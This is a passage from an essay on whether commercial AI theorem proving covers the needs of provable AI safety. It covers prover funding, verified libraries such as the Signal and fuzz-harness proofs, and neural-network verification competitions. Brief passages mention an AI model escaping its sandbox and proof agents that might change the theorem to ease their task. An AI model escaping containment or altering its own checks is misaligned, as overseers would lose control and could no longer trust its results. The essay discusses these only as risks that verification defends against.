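Within about a day, dozens of people had compiled the code. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the result after several independent checkers had accepted it. Two of those checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem, given standard set theory. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran separate checks at the University of Waterloo with two kernels and found no errors. Rubinstein also began a readable account, but its 265-page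 second draft still relied on thirteen statements it did not prove. Mathematicians could thus be confident in the theorem before they had a full explanation of it, and Dalrymple and colleagues hoped for the same in AI safety.

In May 2026, a leading laboratory's agent could solve about one in forty of the Erdős problems it tried. Six months later, a commercial model had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. A donor who funded better general-purpose proof search in May would have been paying for something that the laboratories were about to produce anyway.

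### Who pays, and why

Harmonic and Axiom are the clearest cases of investment in AI theorem proving, since it is their main business. The table's information on earlier rounds comes from Sacra's investor research pages, *Harmonic* and *Axiom Math*. Its information on the latest rounds comes from Harmonic's *Announcing Our Series C Funding* and SiliconANGLE's *Verifiable AI startup Axiom raises $200M to prove AI-generated code is safe* (2026).

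| Company | Date | Raised | Lead investor | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic | September 2024 | $75 million | Sequoia Capital | $325 million |
| Harmonic | July 2025 | $100 million | Kleiner Perkins | about $900 million |
| Harmonic | November 2025 | $120 million | Ribbit Capital | $1.45 billion |
| Axiom | October 2025 | $64 million | B Capital | about $300 million |
| Axiom | March 2026 | $200 million | Menlo Ventures | $1.6 billion |

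These rounds total $295 million for Harmonic and $264 million for Axiom. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia's NVentures backs Harmonic AI in funding round for mathematical superintelligence* (2026) reported that Nvidia's venture arm was among the investors in Harmonic's last round. Spending on mathematics by Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic is much harder to separate out, because the same models also write code and answer customers' questions.

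The companies give several reasons for the work. Harmonic wants to build "mathematical superintelligence", and when it announced its July 2025 round it predicted that Aristotle would help to solve major open problems in mathematics, physics and computer science. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), its chief executive, Tudor Achim, told investors and the press that Harmonic would also use the money to bring Aristotle to industries where reliability is critical. Axiom raised its latest round to extend its work from mathematics to checking AI-written code, and Sacra sees possible customers in quantitative finance. The Information found that some developers at the larger laboratories expect a model that learns hard mathematics to use similar reasoning on other kinds of problem.

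None of these reasons requires anyone to want safer AI. Companies can use proofs that Lean can check as a training signal, since Lean scores them exactly, at any scale, without human markers. The proofs are also good advertising because outsiders can confirm them. The first half of premise 1 is therefore true for proof search, and the spending did not depend on safety donors or regulation.

### Whether the spending would last

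The second half of premise 1 is less certain. Sacra's profile of Axiom, written around the time of its 2026 round, recorded no revenue. If investors lose patience before Axiom finds customers, work on its prover could end, although the proofs it has published would remain.

General models are also overtaking specialised provers. In *AIProver*, Ganesh (2026) tested 39 systems on 771 theorems and proofs that had no public Lean version. A Lean translation passed only if it was valid and faithful to the original. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, passed on 41.9 percent and OpenAI's Codex on 34.1 percent. AIProver, which Ganesh built for the task from an open model, passed on 36.7 percent and did better than Aristotle. When Claude Code used AIProver as an add-on, its score rose to 79.8 percent. Specialised tools therefore still help a great deal, but they may be more useful as add-ons to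 general models than as alternatives to them.

*The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), which lists 50 papers claiming AI-assisted results on open problems, likewise credits several of these results to general products such as ChatGPT. This trend is bad for the startups but matters less to safety researchers who need proofs, because companies will keep improving general models for customers who want help with code and other tasks. Premise 1 could therefore hold even if every company that sells only provers failed.

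A more serious risk is that laboratories keep improving at mathematics but stop producing formal proofs. Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia writes, checks and revises its proofs in ordinary language, and has solved four open Erdős problems this way. OpenAI's repository of AI-written mathematics listed 719 manuscripts by mid-October 2026, after three withdrawals, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026). If models can write reliable enough proofs in ordinary language, their developers may see little reason to do the extra work of producing them in Lean.

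The Riemann proof suggests the opposite. Nobody could have refereed its 250,000 pages in a reasonable time, so without Lean the result would have remained an unconfirmed claim. Human review is expensive even for shorter papers. In October 2026 the Simons Foundation (2026), a private funder of science, announced a $15 million programme with OpenAI and Anthropic to help mathematicians deal with AI, including the assessment of AI-produced research. As machine-made proofs get longer, formal checking becomes more useful to the companies that produce them. These companies will still need to convince people that their proofs are correct, though the advertising motive may fade because few remaining theorems would impress the public as much as the Riemann hypothesis.

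### Access to provers and the upkeep of Lean

Safety researchers have a wide choice of provers. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists two open-source ones, Numina-Lean-Agent and Mistral's Leanstral. Numina-Lean-Agent solved all twelve problems from the 2025 Putnam competition, a difficult exam for North American undergraduates, matching Axiom's prover. Harmonic offers its prover, Aristotle, through a public API that accepts problems in plain English or Lean.

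Outsiders can also rent a general model and connect it to Lean. The basic agent of Tsoukalas and colleagues needs little else and costs a few hundred dollars per solved problem, which a small research group can afford. Agents with free code can still be expensive to run, since Ganesh notes that leading agents often rely on costly commercial models. Outsiders may also have to wait for the strongest systems. OpenAI's ten August results, for example, came from an unreleased model. But Lean can check a closed system's proofs too, and premise 3 looks sound for proof search in mathematics.

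All these provers depend on Lean and its library Mathlib, both free to use. The Lean FRO, a nonprofit, develops Lean. A community of contributors maintains Mathlib with support from a second nonprofit, the Mathlib Initiative. Philanthropists have paid for much of this work. Companies have less reason to fund a free library than a prover, because improving the library also helps their competitors.

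Companies do contribute, however. In November 2026 Axiom released a Lean version of the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,500 pages on algebraic geometry. The Lean version has about 16 million lines, and Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes it as the largest integrated and reusable library of formal mathematics. Anyone can import its definitions and theorems into a new proof.

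A formal library needs maintenance after its release, because Lean changes, definitions need revision, and someone has to keep the parts compatible. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), which came out of a meeting of 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry, calls for subject experts to guide how formal libraries are built and maintained. It also recommends that mathematics departments count such maintenance in hiring and promotion, where they have long given most weight to new theorems. If universities do not reward this work and companies share its benefits with their rivals, a donor's money may achieve more in library maintenance than in proof search.

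It also matters which subjects Mathlib covers. Most of the successes that Tsoukalas and colleagues report came in combinatorics, number theory and convex optimisation, where Mathlib is well developed. Ganesh finds that research-level proofs often need concepts that Mathlib lacks. A prover working on a power grid or a chemical plant would need formal versions of the theory that engineers use for those systems, and even complete coverage of algebraic geometry would be of little help.

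### From mathematics to software and physical systems

Some of what AI provers do in mathematics carries over directly to proofs about engineered systems. Proving a property of a controller, like proving a theorem about primes, requires splitting a goal into cases, finding useful lemmas and learning from error messages. A large part of the work in mathematics is already formalisation, which means translating an existing argument into a language such as Lean. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counted entries in a public register of AI work on Erdős problems and found more formalisations than solutions by AI alone. Engineers often need similar help, since they can usually explain informally why a design should work but need someone to make the explanation exact.

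Provers can also help choose a design. Tsoukalas and colleagues worked on a problem about how fast an optimisation algorithm converges. They left its schedule of step sizes open, and the agent found a new schedule and proved that it gave a better guarantee. An engineer could similarly leave the water-tank controller's threshold open and have a prover look for a value that makes the safety theorem true.

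However, mathematicians usually start with a good statement of the problem. Mathlib already contained an expert-vetted definition of the Riemann hypothesis, so nobody had to work out what the 17 million lines were supposed to prove. When a problem is ambiguous, its author can often clarify it, as the British mathematician Ben Green did after a DeepMind agent solved an easier variant of one of his. Software seldom comes with such a good statement of what it should do. Its purpose may be spread across manuals, old code and users' expectations, and it changes with each release. Proofs about software may also involve less deep theory but far more cases, and the Erdős results do not show how well AI would handle such proofs.

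A proof about a physical system also depends on whether its premises describe that system correctly. Tsoukalas and colleagues worked with the physicist Mario Krenn on which quantum states of light an optical experiment can produce. Physicists had already expressed such experiments as graphs with coloured edges and checked that the graphs describe real light correctly, so the agent could settle several conjectures about the graphs without doing that work. A prover given an equally good model of a water tank or a power station could be just as useful, but success at mathematics gives it no practice in building such a model.

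## Verified code as a commercial product

Companies that sell software and people who worry about dangerous AI both want programs that intruders cannot break into, so software is where commercial proof is most likely to serve safety. This makes it a favourable test for premises 1 and 2 of the redundancy argument, that companies spend heavily on proof and that proof was the missing input. In October and November 2026, two AI laboratories published machine-checked proofs about widely used programs. Both worked on compiled code, the instructions a processor runs, so a compiler bug cannot undermine the proofs.

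### From fuzz tests to theorems

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a joint project between the company's Frontier Red Team, which works on security, and Theorem, a formal-methods startup. Its premise is that AI can now easily find and exploit the bugs in most software, so the usual defences are no longer enough. Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

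The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of partly random inputs and checks for crashes. A library does not run by itself, so someone first writes a harness, a short program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library. The harness for an image library, for example, might pass the bytes to the function that opens picture files.

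A fuzzer checks only the inputs it tries. The researchers turned the test into a theorem by keeping the harness and replacing "the inputs tried" with "every input". The resulting property, as given in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), is that the program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. A memory-safety error is a read or write outside the memory that the program may use at that point. An assertion is a check in the code that stops the program if some condition is false.

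The theorem is that when a processor runs the compiled harness and library on any byte string shorter than 64 MB, the program exits normally. Testing could not establish this, because there are 2^64 possible inputs of just eight bytes, and a fuzzer trying a million a second would need about 585,000 years to get through them.

Trying to prove that a program is safe can expose bugs. Suppose a program sets aside 100 bytes of memory, reads a number n from a file, and copies the next n bytes of the file into that memory. The copying is safe only if n ≤ 100, so the proof needs that fact. If the program rejects larger values before it starts copying, the prover can use that check to finish the proof. Without that check, n could be 255, and the proof cannot be completed. The programmer can then see from the missing fact which check to add.

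OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report on the study, reports that Claude, while building its proofs, found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One bug, in the XML-parsing library libexpat, let certain inputs overflow a buffer. Some of the bugs had gone undetected for years.

The proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. A typical program in the study has 18,000 machine instructions and a proof of 600,000 lines, about 33 lines per instruction. OpenNET also describes two more ambitious exercises. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, conforms to the published standard for the zlib format. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language in Rust and worked on it with Verus, a verification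 tool for Rust programs.

### What the no-crash proofs leave out

*Pre-QED* (2026), a paper on how to specify a verified program's environment, lists what a user of the no-crash proofs still has to trust. The harness and the theorem must express the intended idea of correctness. The mathematical models of the processor and Linux must match the real processor and the real Linux. Rocq's checker must be sound, and so must the compiler, operating system and hardware it depends on.

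The models cover only RISC-V, an open processor design, and single-threaded programs, which do one thing at a time. Most servers use other processors and run many threads at once. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports progress on the first limit. Zellic, a security company, and its partner V12 published an end-to-end proof for a program on x86. Most personal computers and servers use x86, which is much harder to model than RISC-V. Frontier AI models did part of the work, with guidance from human experts.

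The proof also covers only the library calls the harness makes, in the order it makes them. If a harness always opens a file before reading from it, the proof gives no assurance to a developer whose program sometimes reads first. *Pre-QED* gives this as a reason to doubt that fuzzing harnesses are a good basis for verification. Developers write these harnesses to exercise as much code as possible with random bytes, so the calls may not match how real programs use the library.

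Reusing the harness also made the project possible, because nobody had to write a separate specification for each of the 123 libraries. The main expense was the computing used to generate the proofs. *Pre-QED* lists cheaper proof generation and the reuse of proofs for shared components among the improvements needed to make verification as routine as fuzzing.

### AlphaProof Code and Signal

Google DeepMind chose a single target and proved much more about it. Signal is a messaging service known for its strong encryption, and `libsignal` is the code that implements its protocol. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, proved four security properties of this code on AArch64, a processor design common in phones:

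- handshake secrecy: an eavesdropper cannot learn the keys that two people agree on when they first make contact;
- authentication: each person is communicating with the intended partner and not with an impostor;
- forward secrecy: a thief who steals today's keys cannot read yesterday's messages;
- post-compromise security: after such a theft, the conversation becomes secure again once the two devices have exchanged fresh keys.

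The proofs cover PQXDH, the handshake that Signal designed to resist quantum computers, and the Triple Ratchet, which keeps changing the keys during a conversation.

In AlphaProof Code, a person guides one AI agent in writing the specification in Lean and then approves it. Other agents search for proofs without human help, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel confirms that it proves the approved specification. This stops the agents from making their task easier by changing the theorem.

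Chaudhuri and colleagues used two standard kinds of cryptographic proof. Symbolic proofs assume that encryption is unbreakable and are used to check whether an attacker could get round it by intercepting, replaying or recombining messages. Computational proofs do without that assumption and show that an attacker would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. According to the paper, these are the first proofs to connect a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

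The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of Lean, though the announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), mentions only "over three million lines". The roughly 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model matter more to a sceptic, because no proof checks them and people have to trust them. Reading them at a hundred lines an hour would take more than six working weeks, whereas the specification for the water tank was two lines long.

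EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that the proofs cover only a harness program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not all of `libsignal`, so "Signal verified" would also overstate their scope.

### Sorting the properties

Startups have taken up similar work. In October 2026 Harmonic extended Aristotle from mathematics to programs in C and to circuits in Verilog, a language for describing hardware. Its cases include LibTomMath, an open-source library for arithmetic on integers too large for a processor to handle in one step, and Tensordyne, which designs chips for running AI models. Arithmetic code suits a prover trained on mathematics because mathematics already defines the correct output, such as the product for a multiplication routine.

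In Theorem's *lf-lean* project, AI translated 1,276 items from Rocq into Lean, and a tool automatically generated a statement of what made each translation correct. The original served as the specification, so nobody had to define "correct" for each item. Theorem estimated that translating the items by hand would have taken three person-months and verifying them two and a half person-years. However, a faithful translation also preserves any mistakes in the original.

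Published standards are another source of specifications. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how the company writes new cryptographic algorithms in Rust and then proves in Lean that they meet mathematical specifications. SymCrypt is the cryptographic library behind Windows and Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The shipped code rarely resembles the algorithm in the standard, because programmers have rearranged it for speed and for particular processors.

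Sometimes a company has to formulate the property itself. The Monad blockchain accepts transactions before it executes them, so an account could run out of money in between and leave its fees unpaid. category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof in Rocq that any transaction the network accepts will be able to pay at least its fees at execution. The rule that ensures this is intricate because an account may dip into its reserve only under certain conditions, and a small mistake in those conditions could have let people use the network without paying.

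| Property | Example | Source of the specification |
|---|---|---|
| No crash or memory error | Anthropic and Theorem: 239 harnesses | Existing fuzz tests |
| Equivalence to an older version | Theorem: 1,276 translations | The original |
| Conformance to a standard | Microsoft: SymCrypt | Published cryptographic standards |
| Security of a protocol | Chaudhuri and colleagues: Signal | A person guiding an AI agent |
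| A company's own assertion | category.xyz: fees on Monad | The company's design |

In the first three rows, most of the specification existed before anyone looked for a proof, which supports premise 2. OSS-Fuzz had harnesses for its libraries long before Claude could prove anything about them, but it had no easy way to turn a test into a theorem. For these properties, the shortage was of proofs, and companies are now ending it. The last two rows fit the premise less well, since someone had to work out what the proof should establish.

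A clearly stated theorem can still leave out an important requirement. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, describes an AI conversion of zlib to Lean and a proof that decompressing compressed data returns the original, for any data under a gigabyte and any compression level. A program that just copied its input when compressing and decompressing would satisfy the same theorem. Conforming to the zlib standard is a stronger requirement because the output must also be in the right format.

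### What matters for dangerous AI

Someone worried about dangerous AI would want proofs about the computers that run it. For example, they would want proof that an AI agent cannot reach anything outside its sandbox, a sealed-off environment for untrusted code. They would also want proof that nobody can copy a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) without authorisation.

Memory safety helps both to protect AI models from theft and to contain them. According to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, memory-safety bugs account for 70 percent of security vulnerabilities, and an attacker who can write to the wrong part of memory can often take control of a program. The attacker may be a person trying to steal a model or the model itself. A sandbox whose code has no such bugs is harder to escape from, regardless of who paid for the proof or why. Equivalence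 proofs also help because they let engineers move old programs into safer languages without changing what the programs do.

But a sandbox can be free of memory errors and still have a rule that allows a connection it should block. This is a logic bug, in which software violates an unwritten expectation about its behavior. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools look for. The faulty sandbox runs and exits normally, so the no-crash theorem still holds. Anthropic's researchers tried four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, and the simplest worked best, but finding some of these bugs does not show that none remain.

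None of the properties in the table covers isolation between programs or control over who may read a file. The closest is authentication, which Chaudhuri and colleagues prove for people exchanging messages but not for access to a data centre. The proofs also don't restrict what an AI agent does with access it legitimately has. An agent could use a perfectly verified Signal library to send someone instructions for making a weapon.

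Some of the missing properties, such as Tegmark and Omohundro's rule about valid credentials, should not be hard to express. AI companies have an interest in such proofs, since they would lose a great deal if someone stole their models, and they have begun to apply formal methods to their own software. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize the company's toolkit for building agents. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for the company Runtime Verification, consider this a good way to find bugs but note that it does not show whether the toolkit is correct.

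### Why most clients decline

Neither Anthropic's study nor DeepMind's shows that customers will pay for such proofs. Mike Dodds's *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods* draws on his years of sales calls for Galois, a company that runs formal-methods projects for industry. Most calls did not lead to a project, because Dodds could not find one that would help the client. The article is based on a talk from late 2024, before AI made proofs much cheaper.

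Dodds argues that clients are fairly rational and turn down most formal-methods projects because the full cost, including staff time and training, outweighs the full benefit. Famous verified systems such as the seL4 operating-system kernel and the CompCert compiler show what is possible, but research funding paid for them. A commercial project has to be worth more to the client than any other use of the same money.

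One obstacle to selling proofs is that most of their value comes late. A tester can find a few bugs and show them to the client within days, but a proof project starts with definitions and lemmas and delivers most of its value when the main theorem is finished. Clients would ask what they could get for a given budget and number of months, and the answer was often a set of definitions. When Dodds proposed projects that would take four times as long and cost eight times as much, most clients did not call back.

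A deeper obstacle is that many developers do not want more correctness than they have. They have "priced in the existence of bugs", as Dodds puts it, and would rather spend the money on new features or more staff. This was true even of companies that make aircraft or vehicles. One maker of high-assurance systems believed its products were already more reliable than its competitors' and saw that reliability did not affect its sales. But it was very interested in help with compliance testing. It could not sell its product without millions of tests, which its engineers had to write by hand, and this delayed releases.

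Clients also struggle to understand what they are buying. A theorem may run to a thousand lines in a formal language, and small differences in it can matter a great deal. When Galois verified parts of AWS LibCrypto, Amazon's cryptographic library, it gave the client a page of 30 or 40 caveats. Such caveats tend to get lost as engineers explain the result to managers and managers to the public relations team, which may then announce that the system has no bugs. Costs are just as hard to predict. Galois proved one set of results for fixed key sizes, and extending them to keys of any size took nearly as much work again, though it sounds like a minor change.

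Finally, cheaper methods usually come first. A client with no proper test suite gains more from writing one than from a proof. Formal methods make sense only as a final check on code that people have already reviewed and tested thoroughly. Dodds thinks this limits the market to a tiny number of critical components owned by very cautious and wealthy organisations.

### Kleppmann's prediction

A year after that talk, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann was much more optimistic. In *Prediction* (2025), he forecast that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering, for three reasons. Proofs would become far cheaper. AI-written code would increase the need for them, because nobody wants to review it all by hand. And proof checkers would catch language models' mistakes.

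Kleppmann used seL4 to show how expensive proof had been. As of 2009, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C code, and its proof ran to 200,000 lines and took 20 person-years. That is about half a day's work for each line of C, and perhaps a few hundred people in the world had the skills to do it. For most systems, proving the code correct would cost more than the bugs it would remove.

At seL4's rate of 10,000 lines of proof per person-year, Claude's 180 million lines would have taken 18,000 person-years. This comparison exaggerates the gain, because seL4's proof establishes much more than the absence of crashes and machine-written proofs may be needlessly long. But even a hundredth of that figure would be 180 person-years, which no donor or company would have spent on free libraries. The Monad proof, a smaller and more direct comparison, took four person-weeks by hand in July 2025. category.xyz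 would not be surprised if agents could now do more than 95 percent of it, which would leave about one day's work for a person.

So Kleppmann's prediction about cost came true within a year. Lower cost also weakens some of Dodds's objections. AI agents can produce lemmas quickly, and the bugs they find on the way give a client something useful before the main theorem is proved. Galois itself has become more optimistic. Its *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that AI can automate the hardest and slowest parts of verification and so allow it to spread, though Galois has an interest in saying so.

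The evidence that verification has become mainstream is weaker. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) argues that it has, pointing to the growing number of startups and the many leading developers who now talk about it. Keles also cites Theorem's work with Anthropic and Harmonic's work on C programs and circuits as signs that startups are producing economic value beyond mathematics. But the talk and the new startups only show that developers and investors are interested. Anthropic and Google DeepMind chose their own targets, so their results show that the laboratories can supply proofs but do not show that ordinary software companies will buy them.

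Part of the problem, Kleppmann noted, is that users, not developers, often bear the cost of bugs. Let D be what a program's bugs cost its developer, U what they cost everyone else, and C the price of a proof that would remove them. The developer will buy the proof if C < D, but the proof is worth its price to society whenever C < D + U. Suppose D is $10,000 and U is $1 million. A $200,000 proof would save society $1.01 million, but the developer won't buy it. If AI cuts the price to $5,000, the developer will. If D is zero, the developer won't pay anything for a proof.

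Kleppmann's and Dodds's accounts are compatible. AI has cut C sharply, so more projects pass Dodds's test, as Kleppmann predicted. But C also includes the human work of choosing the property and checking that the theorem expresses it, and the cost of that work has fallen more slowly. Lower costs also don't change D, which depends on whether customers, regulators or courts make the developer pay for harm to others. For these reasons, Dodds's account is still the better guide to who will pay for verification.

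### Who pays and who does not

The sectors with real spending are those where the company itself suffers if something goes wrong.

Chip designers cannot easily correct a fault in a processor after manufacture, so they use commercial verification tools such as Synopsys's VC Formal. VC Formal took seven and a half hours to check one circuit for dividing numbers. Harmonic's work with Tensordyne belongs to this established market.

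Cloud companies have reason to pay for verification because they rely on the same few components for all their customers. Cryptography attracts spending for a similar reason, because a small amount of code protects everything else and public standards define what it should do. Amazon worked with Galois on LibCrypto, and Microsoft has its own project to verify SymCrypt. *Function Contracts and Beyond* (2026), a paper on verifying C libraries, cites a blueprint that Apple published in May 2026 for verifying corecrypto, its cryptographic library.

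On a blockchain, a bug can cost operators or their users money directly, so operators will pay to verify properties such as fee solvency on Monad without needing to be persuaded. Lean's list of industrial users includes Nethermind, another blockchain company, and the AI company Mistral. The list doesn't show how much these companies spend, but it suggests that demand would survive the loss of a few investors. Premise 1 is therefore better supported in software than in mathematics, where Axiom had no recorded revenue.

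For open-source libraries, by contrast, D is close to zero and U is very large, because thousands of products may depend on a library such as libexpat while its maintainers earn nothing from most of them. Anthropic and Theorem in effect gave away the no-crash guarantees, without waiting for 123 groups of maintainers to order proofs.

Verified code that is given away still needs upkeep. The proofs are about particular compiled programs, and a new release changes the instructions they describe. Before creating Lean, de Moura created Z3, an automated solver that found thousands of defects at Microsoft, but small edits to the code kept breaking its proofs about whole programs. AI agents may be able to repair a proof after each release, though someone still has to pay for the computing. Maintainers also have to accept the fixes, and *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists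 the failure to adopt verified code as a separate barrier from cost and the lack of tools.

Donated verification work can also concentrate on well-known projects such as Signal. *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* (Bhargavan, 2025) describes how Cryspen, a verification company, had worked with Signal since 2023 and helped analyse both its handshake and a later protocol for changing keys. De Moura's Signal Shot project aims to translate Signal's Rust code into Lean and prove it correct. The Beneficial AI Foundation, a nonprofit led by Max Tegmark, is also verifying `libsignal`. Tegmark describes a division of labour much like DeepMind's, in which people write the specifications and coding agents write the proofs.

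These projects differ in scope, and independent proofs of the same code can expose mistakes in each other's specifications. Still, their overlap is the clearest case in software of safety funders and companies paying for nearly the same work. Another proof about Signal would probably add less than keeping the 239 no-crash proofs valid through each new release, or extending them to calls the harnesses never make. As prices fall, Google or another large user of the libraries may pay for that work too, but the libraries' maintainers have little reason to.

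## Proofs about neural networks themselves

The proofs that Anthropic and Google DeepMind published about compiled code don't cover AI models. A programmer wrote each line of a library like libexpat for a reason, and a prover can use those reasons. It has no such reasons to use with a neural network, because training adjusted the network's numbers until the outputs were good enough. The oldest aim of provable AI safety is to prove theorems about such networks, including the learned controller for the water tank. Better commercial provers help with this only if the hard part is searching for a proof.

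### Bound propagation

A neural network computes in layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of numbers from the previous layer and applies a simple function to it, often ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. To prove something about a whole range of inputs, a verifier can pass ranges through the layers instead of single numbers. This method is called bound propagation, and in its simplest form every range is an interval.

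Two ReLU neurons are enough to compute the distance between two numbers:

|x − y| = ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x).

If x and y each lie between 0 and 1, then x − y and y − x both lie between −1 and 1. ReLU(x − y) and ReLU(y − x) therefore each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum is at most 2. This bound is correct but loose, since the true maximum is 1. The intervals allow both ReLUs to equal 1 at once, which is impossible because x would have to be both greater and less than y.

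The slack grows with depth. Suppose a second layer takes two such distances and computes the distance between them. Both lie between 0 and 1, so the result does too. But the verifier's upper bound for each is 2, so it calculates that their difference is between −2 and 2 and that the result is at most 4. The bound is 8 after a third layer and 1,024 after ten, while the true maximum is still 1. If the safety limit were 5, the proof would fail at the third layer even though the network is safe.

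*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) measured a similar effect in GRUs and LSTMs, two older kinds of network that read text one word at a time. Interval bounds can certify that a small enough change to an earlier word does no harm. The largest change they could certify was typically at least a thousand times smaller for a word 128 positions back than for an adjacent word. Mamba, a newer design, showed no such collapse, so the problem depends partly on the architecture.

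Branching removes the slack by splitting the problem into cases. If x ≥ y, the second ReLU is 0 and the first is at most 1, so the sum is at most 1. The case x < y works the same way. However, n neurons whose sign is undecided can require up to 2^n cases, which is about 2 × 10^90 for 300 neurons.

Better bounds postpone the need to branch. For t between −1 and 1, ReLU(t) is never above the straight line (t + 1)/2. Using this line for both neurons gives

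|x − y| ≤ (x − y + 1)/2 + (y − x + 1)/2 = 1.

Here x and y cancel, and the verifier gets the true maximum without splitting anything. Linear bounds can still be loose. When x = y, they allow a value of 1 although the distance is 0, and this error carries into later layers. The strongest verifiers therefore combine linear bounds with branching. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that such methods can make "stupid mistakes" but are effective in practice.

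An AI prover trained on mathematics is good at finding a short argument among a huge number of candidates. Neural network verification already has a known method, in which the verifier bounds the value of every neuron and splits the problem into cases where the bounds are too loose. The difficulty is doing this without an impossible amount of arithmetic.

### What verifiers could do in 2026

Researchers compare their tools every year at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool solves it by proving the property or by finding an input that violates it. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported eight teams, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner,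 Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reported eleven teams with thirteen tools.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 percent. It proved the property in 1,982 and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. The table shows its results on some of the problem sets.

| Problem set | Parameters (learned numbers) | Property | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
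| Drone controller | 275 | The controller keeps the drone stable | 80 of 80 |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Rewordings of a sentence get the same label | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The network gives suitable turn advice | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Small pixel changes do not alter the label | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | Same | 36 of 45 |
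| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | Same | 160 of 200 |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | Same | 18 of 18 |

Tools have become better at verifying the collision-avoidance networks, which have 300 neurons each. The first attempts took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

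The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its problems allow only one pixel to change. The vision transformers are much smaller but much harder to verify. Transformers, which also underlie today's language models, use an attention mechanism that multiplies and normalises quantities that all depend on the input, and this is harder to bound than ReLU.

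For the vision transformers, the verifier must prove local robustness, meaning that the network's label for an image stays the same under any change of at most 1/255 of the full range to each pixel value. The proposers made the networks shallow and narrow so that the tools might succeed. The networks have two or three layers and label about 60 percent of ordinary images correctly. The proposers also removed the images that a simple method could verify, so the winner's 61.5 percent covers only the harder cases. A language model with 70 billion parameters is nearly a million times larger than these transformers.

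Another tool, ACT, is officially credited with solving all 200 of these problems, but this result may not be reliable. The proposers had removed the images for which they could find a counterexample, so a tool that wrongly answered "proved" would be unlikely to lose points. ACT finished tenth overall and lost points for incorrect answers on two other problem sets.

The sentence classifier is the closest the competition comes to chatbots. One version detects when users ask whether they are talking to a machine. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which a network with 4,000 parameters classifies. The verifier draws a box around the lists for several rewordings of a sentence and checks whether every point in the box gets the right label. In 662 of the 1,080 cases, at least one point got the wrong label. A proof covers the classifier but not the language model that produces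 the lists.

Unlike Lean, neural network verifiers usually do not produce proofs that a small kernel can check. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs as a long-term goal. Commercial provers could help, for instance by proving that a verifier's code is correct. This would make the verifier's answers more trustworthy but would not let it handle larger networks.

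Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University used Claude Code to build a verifier called Vibecheck in two months. It came second in the competition, solving 3,108 problems, only 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, which rests on years of research. But it used much the same methods and ran into the same difficulties, solving 55.5 percent of the vision-transformer problems. Commercial AI has made good verifiers much less work to write, but Vibecheck did not extend verification to much larger networks.

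### Compact proofs

If there are too many cases to check, an explanation of how the network works might make most of the checks unnecessary. Gross and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which algorithm a trained network has learned. They tried to prove a lower bound on the accuracy of small transformers trained to output the largest number in a list.

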